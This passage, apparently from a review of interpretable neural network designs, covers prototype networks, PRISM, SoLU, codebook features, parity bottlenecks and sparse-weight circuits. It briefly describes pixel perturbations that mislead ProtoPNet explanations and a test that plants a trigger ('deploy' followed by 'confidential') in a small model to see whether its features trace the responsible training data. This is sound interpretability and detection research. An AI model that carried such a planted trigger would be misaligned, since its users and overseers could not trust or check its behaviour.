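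2. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. The network measures its distance from all 49 patches, converts the distances to similarity scores and keeps the highest.
3. A linear layer gives each species a total, which is a weighted sum of the similarity scores. The highest total wins.

For a prototype p, the score is

s(p) = max over patches z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when a patch and a prototype coincide. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best patch scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

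Each species has ten prototypes, so there are 2,000 in all. Chen and colleagues first train the backbone and the prototypes together, holding the linear layer fixed. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. Training minimises

classification loss + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

The clustering loss, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over the training images. Minimising it pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the correct species. The separation loss, Sep, is the negative of the same average computed with prototypes of the wrong species, so minimising it pushes patches away from those prototypes.

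At this point each prototype is a vector with no picture attached. The next step replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species, so the explanation can display that patch. Chen and colleagues proved that if the replacement moves the prototypes only slightly, correct predictions made with enough confidence don't change. Finally, they refit the linear layer and push the weights between prototypes and other species towards zero, so the network relies less on what a bird doesn't look like.

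They compared ProtoPNet with the same backbones trained on the same cropped photographs without prototypes:

| Backbone | Accuracy with prototypes | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Prototypes raised accuracy for the two older VGG backbones and lowered it for the other four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but gave the user three times as many prototypes to check.

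### Patches that match for the wrong reason

Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the yellow wing stripes of one species of warbler. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that the explanations are interpretable only if ProtoPNet rates two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They found cases where ProtoPNet rated patches as similar that look different to people, and cases of the reverse.

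In the first experiment, the researchers took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network had matched sensibly, such as a head matched to a head. They then searched for a small change to the pixel values, at most 8 on a scale of 255, that would move the match to another part of the image. In one case the head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the real head had received, and the network still named the right species. They tried this on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. At least one match moved in 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93% with a ResNet-34.

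Nobody would make such changes by accident, so we can infer little about ordinary photographs from that result. The second experiment is more worrying in practice, because the problem it tests could easily arise when a dataset combines images from two sources. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training images as heavily compressed JPEGs, which leaves artefacts that people barely notice. The networks' overall accuracy was about 81% when the test images of those species had the same compression, and about 47% when they didn't. The images of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the compressed species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

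The networks were therefore relying heavily on compression artefacts. Their explanations still showed pairs of bird parts that looked alike, and nothing in them indicated that compression mattered. The predictions did depend on the similarity scores, so intervening on the prototypes would have confirmed that the network used them, but the pictures didn't show what the scores measured.

The gap arises because the prototype layer compares vectors from the backbone, an ordinary neural network, and training rewards any vector that helps separate the species. If compression helps, a patch's vector can encode it along with the shape of the beak, and either may then bring the patch close to a prototype. Concept bottlenecks leak in a similar way, since a score for black wings could also encode the species. A picture is even easier to misread than a name because it shows colour, shape, texture and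 background together without indicating which of them mattered.

The explanation can also misidentify which part of the photograph affected the score. ProtoPNet stretches its 7 × 7 map of similarity scores over the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. But in a deep network, each patch depends on pixels far outside its own square of the grid. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on these models, describes a benchmark for this problem that alters the background of a photograph and measures how much the prototype scores change. A large change means that the network was using something outside the highlighted region. Elhadri and colleagues warn that such measures may not work for harder comparisons, such as between several models.

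### Whether people can use the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. Two of them, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The other two highlight regions of the image. The tasks involved birds that most people can't identify, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

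Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four possible predictions, each with its explanation, they picked the correct one about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures cover the highlighting methods as well as the prototype networks. For the prototype networks, Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched parts were, and the ratings diverged from both networks' similarity scores.

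The study probably made prototypes look more useful than they are, because its explanations were much simpler than the models' full explanations. A ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction includes ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights, but participants saw little more than the matches. The ProtoTree for birds has 511 decision nodes, and participants made only the last two decisions. Even so, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, which is a lot of accuracy to give up for explanations that often failed to expose errors.

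Newer studies are more encouraging, though they mostly use easier tests. *Tell me why* (2025) tested whether each prototype stands for one thing, using 50 images in which that prototype had affected the prediction. On average, 86% of its images fitted a single category, such as "breast" or "beak". A consistent prototype is easier to name, but this doesn't show that it helps anyone catch a mistake, and *Tell me why* says that judging clinical value would take a more complex study like HIVE. In *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototypes to a network after training, participants saw explanations for the two leading classes and did better than chance at saying which one the network had chosen.

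*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to practical use. It showed 25 people prototypes from an agent that drives a simulated racing car, and told another 25 only that no explanation was available. It reports that the prototypes helped people anticipate the agent's failures but didn't raise their overall confidence. That is better than raising confidence without helping people anticipate failures, which is close to what HIVE found. But the study covered only 50 people and one driving game, so it gives limited grounds for optimism.

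### Closing the gap by changing the training

Researchers have proposed many changes to training that might bring the network's similarity closer to a person's. Elhadri and colleagues list several:

- PIP-Net pretrains the backbone without labels and adds a loss that rewards similar representations for altered versions of the same image.
- LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, so a user can see whether a match depends on colour.
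- An alignment loss hides everything except the highlighted part and penalises the network if its highlighting then changes.
- ProtoPDebug lets people flag misleading prototypes, then retrains the network with a penalty for learning them again.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested remedies for the problems in both of their experiments. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the head-to-stomach attack from 99.5% to 34% for ResNet-18 and from 93% to 27% for ResNet-34, but it also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. For the compression problem, they compressed training images of every species at random. The gap between compressed and uncompressed test images shrank to less than two points, and accuracy stayed close to that of a normal ProtoPNet. However, a developer has to know about the artefact beforehand to use this remedy, and interpretable networks are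 meant partly to help people discover such artefacts.

Elhadri and colleagues conclude that prototype models in general are not interpretable in practice, because the networks learn their prototypes without any guidance about what is meaningful to people. Separate training runs also produce different prototypes. But their survey includes a case where prototypes did expose a shortcut. A PIP-Net trained to classify skin lesions had a prototype for coloured patches, which appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. Unlike compression artefacts, coloured patches are something a person can see in a picture.

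### Removing a bad prototype

A dermatologist who finds such a prototype will want to get rid of it. Setting its weights to zero can lower accuracy, and retraining the whole network may take days and introduce new problems. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, instead prepare a large set of almost equally good models in advance, a small region of the Rashomon set. They freeze the backbone and the prototypes and vary only the weights w of the final layer. Near the best weights w*, the training loss is approximately

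L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. All the weights with a loss below a chosen limit fill an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means requiring its weight to be zero, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. Every point on the slice is a model that doesn't use the prototype and still has an acceptable training loss. If the slice misses the ellipsoid, no such model exists in the set, and the software tells the user so.

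If two prototypes of a species always have the same score, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Weights of (1, 1) and (0, 2) are then equivalent, so the user can remove the first prototype and shift its weight to the second without changing the predictions. Real prototypes don't match this exactly, but in one example from Donnelly and colleagues, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

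They tested the method on birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones for each. Preparing the set took under 20 minutes each time, and test accuracy remained stable as they removed up to 100 prototypes at random. Deleting the prototypes and refitting the remaining weights also preserved accuracy, so the main advantages of the prepared set are quick interaction and a warning when a prototype is indispensable.

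This makes prototype models much easier to correct, but only for faults a user can see. The backbone stays the same, so information it has mixed into all its patches remains available to the other prototypes. If every prototype of a species responds partly to compression, choosing among them will not make the model ignore it.

### Prototypes in language models

Language has no obvious equivalent of a visual part such as a beak, so *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) compares whole sentences. It uses a pretrained language model to turn each film review into a vector, then matches it against prototype reviews. The classifier was about 83% accurate, but Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying language model is still a black box. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) puts prototypes inside a language model, where they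 replace self-attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions in a text. Some of these prototypes came to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman".

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest tests, on PRISM, a family of language models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. PRISM keeps the usual backbone and adds prototypes at the very end, just before the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from a hidden vector z.

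1. It measures the cosine similarity between z and each prototype, which is how closely the two point in the same direction. It keeps the k highest positive values, aᵢ, and sets the rest to zero.
2. It adds up the active prototypes, each multiplied by its similarity: ẑ = Σaᵢpᵢ. Whatever this sum misses is the residual, r = z − ẑ.
3. The output matrix W converts both parts into scores for every possible next token: Wz = Wr + ΣaᵢWpᵢ.

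Each prototype therefore has a fixed list of tokens that it favours. After "The Riverwalk in San", for example, an active prototype supports "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". Training penalises a large residual and adds two clustering losses. One pulls each prototype towards its nearest token vector, and the other pulls each token vector towards its nearest prototype. Each prototype acts as the centre of a group of similar contexts from the training text, which a user can look up. Unlike ProtoPNet, PRISM doesn't replace its prototypes with real examples.

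Because of step 3, the prototypes and the residual always add up to z, so deleting the prototypes after training would leave the model's predictions exactly the same. The layer can affect PRISM's performance only through training, by changing the vectors that the backbone produces and the matrix applied to them.

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary models with the same backbones on 10 billion tokens. Benchmark scores are averages over seven tasks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

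| Training text | Parameters | Benchmark score, ordinary / PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary / PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.23 / 42.91 | 21.45 / 23.56 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.20 / 44.88 | 17.83 / 20.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.35 / 45.22 | 16.18 / 18.38 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.89 / 48.95 | 15.24 / 15.96 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 49.67 / 47.32 | 15.50 / 17.90 |

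PRISM had worse perplexity than the ordinary model in every comparison. It matched the ordinary model's benchmark score only in the largest FineWeb-Edu run. That run used 16,384 prototypes with 32 active, while the smaller models used 8,192 with 256 active, so the better result may come from the settings rather than from size. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach the score the ordinary model reached with 10 billion.

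Ley and colleagues removed the prototypes and the residual in turn from a 124-million-parameter PRISM trained on simple children's stories. The loss rose from 1.25 by 8.08 without the prototypes and by 0.64 without the residual, which is the part the prototypes don't explain. The model's predictions therefore depend much more on the prototypes than on the residual, but the residual still matters because a rise of 0.64 nearly doubles the perplexity.

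The prototypes can also be used to control what the model generates. Ley and colleagues used keywords to find 86 prototypes associated with sexual content in the largest model, then subtracted five times those prototypes' contribution from the token scores. Across 50,000 pairs of generated texts, another language model's rating of the sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale of 0 to 2, while its rating of text quality barely changed. Subtracting the contribution once would have cancelled it, so this intervention also pushed the scores in the opposite direction. The result shows that intervening on these prototypes can reduce sexual content, but not that they were its only source.

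### Whether the backbone changes

A prototype layer can work without changing the backbone at all. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) fitted one to DINOv2, a vision model whose weights were frozen, so the layer could only read the features DINOv2 already had. The layer describes each image with at most 16 of 1,024 learned concepts, a map of where they occur and a code for how each one looks. A decoder then reconstructs DINOv2's summary of the image from that description alone. On ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs, a linear classifier scored 83.2% using the reconstructed summaries and 83.4% using the originals.

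ProtoPNet's clustering and separation losses act on the patch features its backbone produces, so they must change those features to some extent. But Chen and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones on accuracy, which doesn't measure how much the features changed.

Ley and colleagues measured the change in PRISM. They took an ordinary model already trained on the children's stories and added prototypes, training only the prototypes, the output matrix and, in some runs, a small adapter between the backbone and the prototypes. The resulting model's loss was about the same as PRISM's. But the similarity between a prototype and its closest real token vector averaged at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 when the backbone and prototypes were trained together. The ordinary backbone's vectors weren't grouped in a way that a small set of prototypes could capture.

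There were also signs of the change before the final layer. At layer 10 of 12, similarity between two tokens' hidden vectors was a much better guide to which prototypes they would share in PRISM (0.72) than in the ordinary model (0.30). That comparison favours PRISM, since the prototypes were its own. A fairer test used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rebuild hidden vectors from a few active units. Replacing the final hidden vectors with these reconstructions raised the loss by 0.47 in the ordinary model and 0.26 in PRISM. The increase was 0.33 in a version of PRISM without the clustering losses, so about two-thirds of the improvement remained without them.

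Prototype layers change the features a network learns only if their training losses reach the backbone. In PRISM, they did, and the features became easier to break into readable parts at nearly the same loss. But the network's measure of similarity can still differ from a person's. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their ProtoPNets with the full clustering and separation losses, and the networks still grouped bird images by file compression. PRISM's prototypes are at the last step, so they can show which patterns supported a token but not how the earlier layers produced those patterns. Ley and colleagues suggest putting prototypes inside the intermediate layers to find out.

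## Sparse activations: making fewer units fire

PRISM keeps only a few prototypes active for each token at the last step, while designs with sparse activations apply the same kind of limit inside the network.

The triangle that stored three features in two units shows why the limit might make units easier to read. A date set the units to (−0.5, 0.87), so storing it took both of them. If only one unit may be active at a time, that pattern is impossible, and each feature has to settle on one unit. Designers limit activity in several ways:

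- A penalty adds a term such as λΣ|hᵢ| to the training loss, where hᵢ is the value of unit i. It pushes values towards zero, though many may stay slightly above it.
- A top-k rule, as in PRISM, sets all but the k highest values to exactly zero.
- A changed activation function lets strongly active units suppress weaker ones.

### Sparse units can still share features

With three features and two units, a network that can't use overlapping directions has to drop a feature or let two features share a unit. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that features often share a unit. They trained networks in which only one unit was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic units.

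They explain this with a network that has a single on-off unit. Each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature has its own correct next token.

- If the unit fires only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise has to guess among three. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the unit fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

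Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic unit. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic, and they turned to sparse autoencoders fitted after training. Their example depends on units being scarce, since four units, one per feature, would reduce the loss to zero. But units can still become polysemantic when there are enough to spare, as Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024.

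Units can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, yet both units respond to both features. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives each feature its own unit and loses no information. A sparsity constraint that did only this would leave the network with the same features on more readable axes. No rotation can give each feature in the triangle its own unit, so the network would have to lose features, merge them or get more units.

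### The Softmax Linear Unit

A transformer, the usual design for language models, alternates attention layers with feedforward layers, which process each token's vector separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the feedforward layers to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), with softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, and SoLU multiplies each value by its share. For a layer with the values (4, 1, 4, 1):

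1. The exponentials are about (54.6, 2.7, 54.6, 2.7), which add up to 114.6.
2. The shares are therefore (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024).
3. The outputs are (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02).

The strong units went from four times as active as the weak ones to 80 times as active. SoLU also favours features that have a unit to themselves. It shrinks (4, 0, 0, 0) only slightly, to (3.79, 0, 0, 0), but it shrinks (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

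SoLU on its own made units seem much easier to interpret, but the networks performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. This operation subtracts the average of the layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Leaving out its learned scale and shift, it has this effect:

| Input | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
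|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

The highest value in the first row is about ten times the highest in the second before normalisation, but less than twice as high afterwards. Researchers inspected the values in the middle column, but the next layer received the values in the last column. A feature spread thinly over several units could therefore look negligible and still affect the output.

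Because layer normalisation ignores the overall scale of its input, the softmax's denominator cancels out:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A network trained with x · exp(x) would give identical outputs. The exponential still amplifies strong units relative to weak ones, but dividing by the total changes only the numbers that people inspect.

With extra normalisation, SoLU networks of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary networks between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. To test readability, some of the researchers looked at text excerpts that strongly activated a unit, without knowing which network the unit came from. They spent a minute or two on each unit and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In networks of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of units were interpretable in ordinary networks and about 60% in SoLU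 networks. At 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. The researchers judged 60 units per network, so the difference at 64 layers is about five units and could easily be chance. A 16-layer network with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU networks, so the normalisation may explain part of the improvement.

The new units did make networks easier to explore. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with the first feedforward layer of ordinary networks, but with the new units they found early-layer units for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

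Elhage and colleagues also found signs of hidden features. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after normalisation than before it. This check was informal and unblinded, and it covered only one unit. But it fits the finding that performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered once normalisation could bring them back. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their interpretability test too, because a unit can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly.

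SoLU probably moved some features onto single units and left others spread out at low values. Elhage and colleagues describe networks with and without SoLU as performing equivalent computations, which would make this mostly a change of basis. However, they counted how many units people could label in each network and didn't match features between the two. Equal performance alone can't show whether the networks learned the same features.

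### Codebook features

A top-k rule leaves no small values to hide in. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, applied one to a learned list of vectors, or codes, usually 10,000 of them. The network compares a layer's activation vector a with every code by cosine similarity. It then replaces a with the plain sum of the k most similar codes:

a → Σ cᵢ, over the k codes closest to a

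Each code is either present or absent, and its magnitude is fixed. A choice of eight codes from 10,000 carries at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 for an ordinary vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the outputs of the attention heads, the feedforward layers or both in trained transformers. They then fine-tuned the models on the usual next-token loss, plus a term that keeps the chosen codes close to the activations they replace.

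Their largest network had 410 million parameters. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, it predicted the next token with these accuracies:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 50.5% |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 46.8% |
| Codebooks on attention, 8 codes active | 46.7% |
| Codebooks on attention, 64 codes active | 48.4% |
| Codebooks on feedforward layers, 100 codes active | 42.5% |
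| Codebooks on feedforward layers, 16 groups with 64 codes active in each | 48.5% |

With eight codes, the constraint reduced accuracy about as much as switching to a network less than half the size. Accuracy fell less in a one-layer network trained on children's stories, from 59.3% without codebooks to 57.9% with eight attention codes.

The clearest evidence about what codes mean comes from an artificial task with 100 two-digit numbers, each of which could be followed by only ten others. On average, 97.1% of the activations of codes associated with a particular number were on that number, compared with 70.5% for the best ordinary units when they caught the same share of that number's occurrences. Replacing one number's codes with another's in the feedforward layers made the network predict what should follow the second number. But this network, which produced the cleanest codes, had only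 one active in each codebook, and just 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. Allowing 128 active codes raised the figure to 96%.

Even there, some codes stood for several numbers, especially in later layers. Numbers that shared a code tended to have similar successors. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' argument, since a network loses little by merging two features that lead to the same prediction.

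Codes also gave people some control over what the language models wrote. Tamkin and colleagues found codes that were active throughout texts on one topic, then switched them on while the 410-million-parameter network generated text. Replacing one code in each relevant codebook raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 47.5%, and replacing all eight raised it to 95%. For songs, the share rose from 20% to 32.5% and then 85%. The test only searched for keywords, and any text containing "player" or "league" counted as football, so it shows that the codes affect the topic but doesn't measure the quality of the text. These networks had codebooks only on attention, so the feedforward layers could still pass on information without codes.

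When Tamkin and colleagues froze the 410-million-parameter network and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell from about 46% to 31%. Evidently, a few codes couldn't summarise the original activations well until fine-tuning changed them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that anyone reading the codes is interpreting a new network. Its concepts may still be old ones, because fine-tuning started from pretrained weights and could have rearranged existing features.

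### Making long lists affordable

Gao and colleagues note in their survey of intrinsic interpretability that codebooks remain untested on larger models. One obstacle is that the network has to store every code and compare each activation with all of them. Codebooks roughly halved the 410-million-parameter network's generation speed even with a fast search method.

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) describes a way to reduce the computation needed to choose which units fire. To choose among a million units, the network computes two lists of 1,000 scores and looks for the pairs with the highest combined scores. It selects eight units at a time, each purely linear. Language models with these layers had lower perplexity than models with ordinary feedforward layers using the same amount of compute, so sparse activation does not have to reduce performance.

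There is much less evidence on readability. In a four-layer network trained on children's stories, Schug compared the combinations of units that different words activated. Names activated similar combinations, as did "dog" and words for other animals, but the nearest matches for "wore" made no apparent sense. This suggests that some groups of units are meaningful, but it doesn't show what each unit does or whether an ordinary network contains equivalent groups.

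### Parity bottleneck layers

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, avoid storing the long list at all. Their ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before every feedforward layer. The bottleneck replaces the incoming vector x with a weighted sum of a few directions φᵢ from a list fixed before training:

x̂ = Σ aᵢφᵢ, over the selected features i

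Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i. The network also rescales x̂ to the length of the original vector. Training can change which features respond to an input, but not the features' directions. Mack and colleagues bet that any long list of nearly perpendicular directions will produce interpretable features if only a few can be active at once, so they chose a list that takes little computation.

Each feature's direction is computed from its index, written in binary. For each of the d coordinates, a fixed mask selects some of the binary digits. The coordinate is +1/√d if the selected digits contain an even number of ones and −1/√d if the number is odd. Feature 5, for example, is 101. If a mask selects the first and last digits, there are two ones and the coordinate is positive. If it selects only the first, there is one and the coordinate is negative. The "parity" in the name refers to whether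 the number of ones is even or odd. The processor can compute each direction when needed instead of fetching it from memory.

The first d directions are an exception, since each is just one coordinate of the vector. Mack and colleagues proved that the overlap between any two directions in the list is at most

2/√d + 1/d

This is about 0.06 for vectors of 1,024 numbers and 0.04 for vectors of 2,048. In the triangle, the overlap between any two directions was 0.5 in size.

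The network finds active features by searching a hierarchy. The version with three levels works like this:

1. It scores the 1,024 single-coordinate features and keeps the 16 strongest, whether positive or negative.
2. Each of those has 256 children on the next level, which holds about 32,000 features. The network scores these 4,096 candidates and keeps 32.
3. Each of the 32 has 256 children among the roughly 131,000 features on the last level. The network scores these 8,192 candidates and keeps 64.

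A feature can therefore be active only if at least one of its parents is. The links between parents and children are random, so a parent isn't a more general concept than its child. The hierarchy saves computation but doesn't organise the features in a way people can read. Two-level versions stop after the second step, with 48 active features.

In early trials, as many as 90% of features stopped firing altogether. Mack and colleagues fixed this by adjusting each score for that feature's running average and spread before choosing the strongest. All their networks trained on the usual next-token loss, and one also had two additional losses. A variance loss rewards features whose strength varies between the tokens that activate them:

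L_var = −(average over features of the variance of aᵢ)

It ignores features that are active on too few tokens in a batch. A reconstruction loss penalises the squared difference between x and x̂. The variance loss had a weight of 0.05 and the reconstruction loss 0.1.

### The ParityTransformer against dense networks

Mack and colleagues trained networks with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. They compared them with ordinary, or dense, networks of the same size whose training stopped at about the same loss. The larger ones, all with two levels, had these results:

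| | Dense | Parity | Parity with extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 2.828 | 2.808 | 2.842 |
| Perplexity on varied text (lower is better) | 18.23 | 17.65 | 18.56 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 37.0% | 38.5% | 37.6% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 29.3% | 31.1% | 26.4% |

Mack and colleagues say that ParityTransformers match or beat the dense networks on every measure, which is true of the larger version without extra losses. But the version with extra losses, which they used for most of the interpretability tests, did worse than the dense network on three of the four measures.

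The networks with matched scores also differed greatly in training time. The dense network needed only 3 billion tokens to reach roughly the loss that the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer reached with 20 billion. The ParityTransformer also took 1.22 times as long per token, so its training took about eight times as long overall. For the 203-million-parameter size, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 14. The overhead was smaller for the larger network, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. At the larger size, an ordinary top-k layer would have taken more than three times as long per token as the dense network, so the parity method did make the bottleneck itself much faster.

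### Comparison with post-hoc sparse autoencoders

Mack and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to the dense networks and compared their features with those of the ParityTransformer. SAEBench, a set of tests for such features, gave mixed results:

| Test | Parity | Top-k autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a known property from a few features | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
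| Predicting activity from a written description | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

The ParityTransformer also showed almost no absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. A feature for words beginning with "s" might not fire on "snake", for example. But the model's features were harder to describe in words, a serious weakness in a design meant for human readers. The ParityTransformer's lead on the first test is small, and Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several such tests.

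Interventions are better evidence that a network uses its features. For example, a network may favour "she" after the prompt "The nurse said that". Mack and colleagues changed a few features to make the internal state more like the one for "The doctor said that", and checked whether the network switched to "he". They ran similar tests with the names of people in a sentence and with the years a war began and ended. On all three tasks, flipping the answer took fewer edits to ParityTransformer features than to autoencoder features.

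However, the comparison may favour the ParityTransformer. Mack and colleagues chose which layer to edit by testing all token positions, then made their edits only at the final token. For pronouns and years, they edited layer 1 of the dense network but layers 6 and 10 of the ParityTransformer. At layer 1 of the dense network, the final token's vector may not yet contain much information about the occupation or the year. The year test also had only 17 to 23 usable prompt pairs per run.

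The ParityTransformer had a smaller advantage in steering. A language model rated how strongly the generated text shifted towards a chosen concept. The highest average rating was about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the dense network, out of a maximum of 2. The ParityTransformer's text also stayed more fluent as the steering got stronger. Mack and colleagues steered the ParityTransformer at many layers and the dense network at one, because these methods worked best for each network.

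In another test, researchers fine-tuned a small ParityTransformer to write "confidential" after "deploy", then used its features to search for the training documents responsible. The features did about as well as autoencoders fitted to the same network, although precision was low for both. A developer could therefore search at every layer without training a separate autoencoder for each.

Mack and colleagues argue that their features must be the ones the network uses, since each feedforward layer receives only the selected features. This is an advantage over an autoencoder fitted after training, but it applies only to the feedforward layers. Attention still reads the original vectors, so information can bypass the bottleneck along a residual path. In early experiments, a bottleneck before attention gave a similar loss but less interpretable features.

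A feature's strength can also carry more than one meaning. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, so Mack and colleagues counted them as separate features. Tamkin and colleagues had warned that a direction with variable strength can encode several things this way, so they gave their codes a fixed length.

The ParityTransformer must have learned a different internal code from the dense network's, because its feedforward layers had to use directions fixed in advance. Whether it learned different concepts is less clear. Mack and colleagues compared parity features in one network with autoencoder features in another, so any advantage could come from the network or from the feature-extraction method. They could separate these explanations by fitting a parity bottleneck to a frozen dense network, as Tamkin and colleagues did with codebooks, and by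 fitting an autoencoder to the ParityTransformer and comparing its features with the dense network's autoencoder features.

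## Sparse weights: how they are trained and what circuits appear

A ParityTransformer limits how many features are active at once, but its feedforward layers can still connect each feature to every unit, or neuron, so a person has thousands of connections to follow. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), they trained language models with far more neurons than usual but gave each neuron only a few dozen connections.

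The triangle of city names, dates and code shows why sparse weights might discourage superposition. Storing the three features in two units took five nonzero weights, with one for city names and two each for dates and code. Giving each feature its own unit takes three units but only three weights. Superposition therefore saves units but uses more weights, so a limit on nonzero weights favors separate units. A designer can also add units to a sparse network without adding nonzero weights. This partly answers Bricken and colleagues, whose example of a polysemantic unit depended on a shortage of units.

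### Training with most weights at zero

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. They learn to predict the next token of Python code, which earlier OpenAI models had generated for the purpose. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, updates all of them as usual.
2. In each weight matrix, a fixed number of the largest weights (ignoring their signs) keep their values, and the rest become zero.

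Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights. If the update produces (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.05), the matrix becomes (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0). The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so they can become nonzero again. If the next update adds (0, 0.3, 0.2, 0), the result is (0.9, −0.1, 0.2, 0), and the third weight replaces the second. Training can therefore change which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

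The network starts out dense, and the limit on nonzero weights usually tightens steadily over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The rule also covers biases and the vectors that represent tokens. Some networks described as sparse have far more nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses the same rule but extracts its circuits from models with 25% of their weights nonzero, 250 times the share in the sparsest models.

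Gao and colleagues also limited activations, though much less strictly, leaving about one in four nonzero at each point where they applied the limit. They left one part of the network dense, which is a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. A person can read the table directly, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

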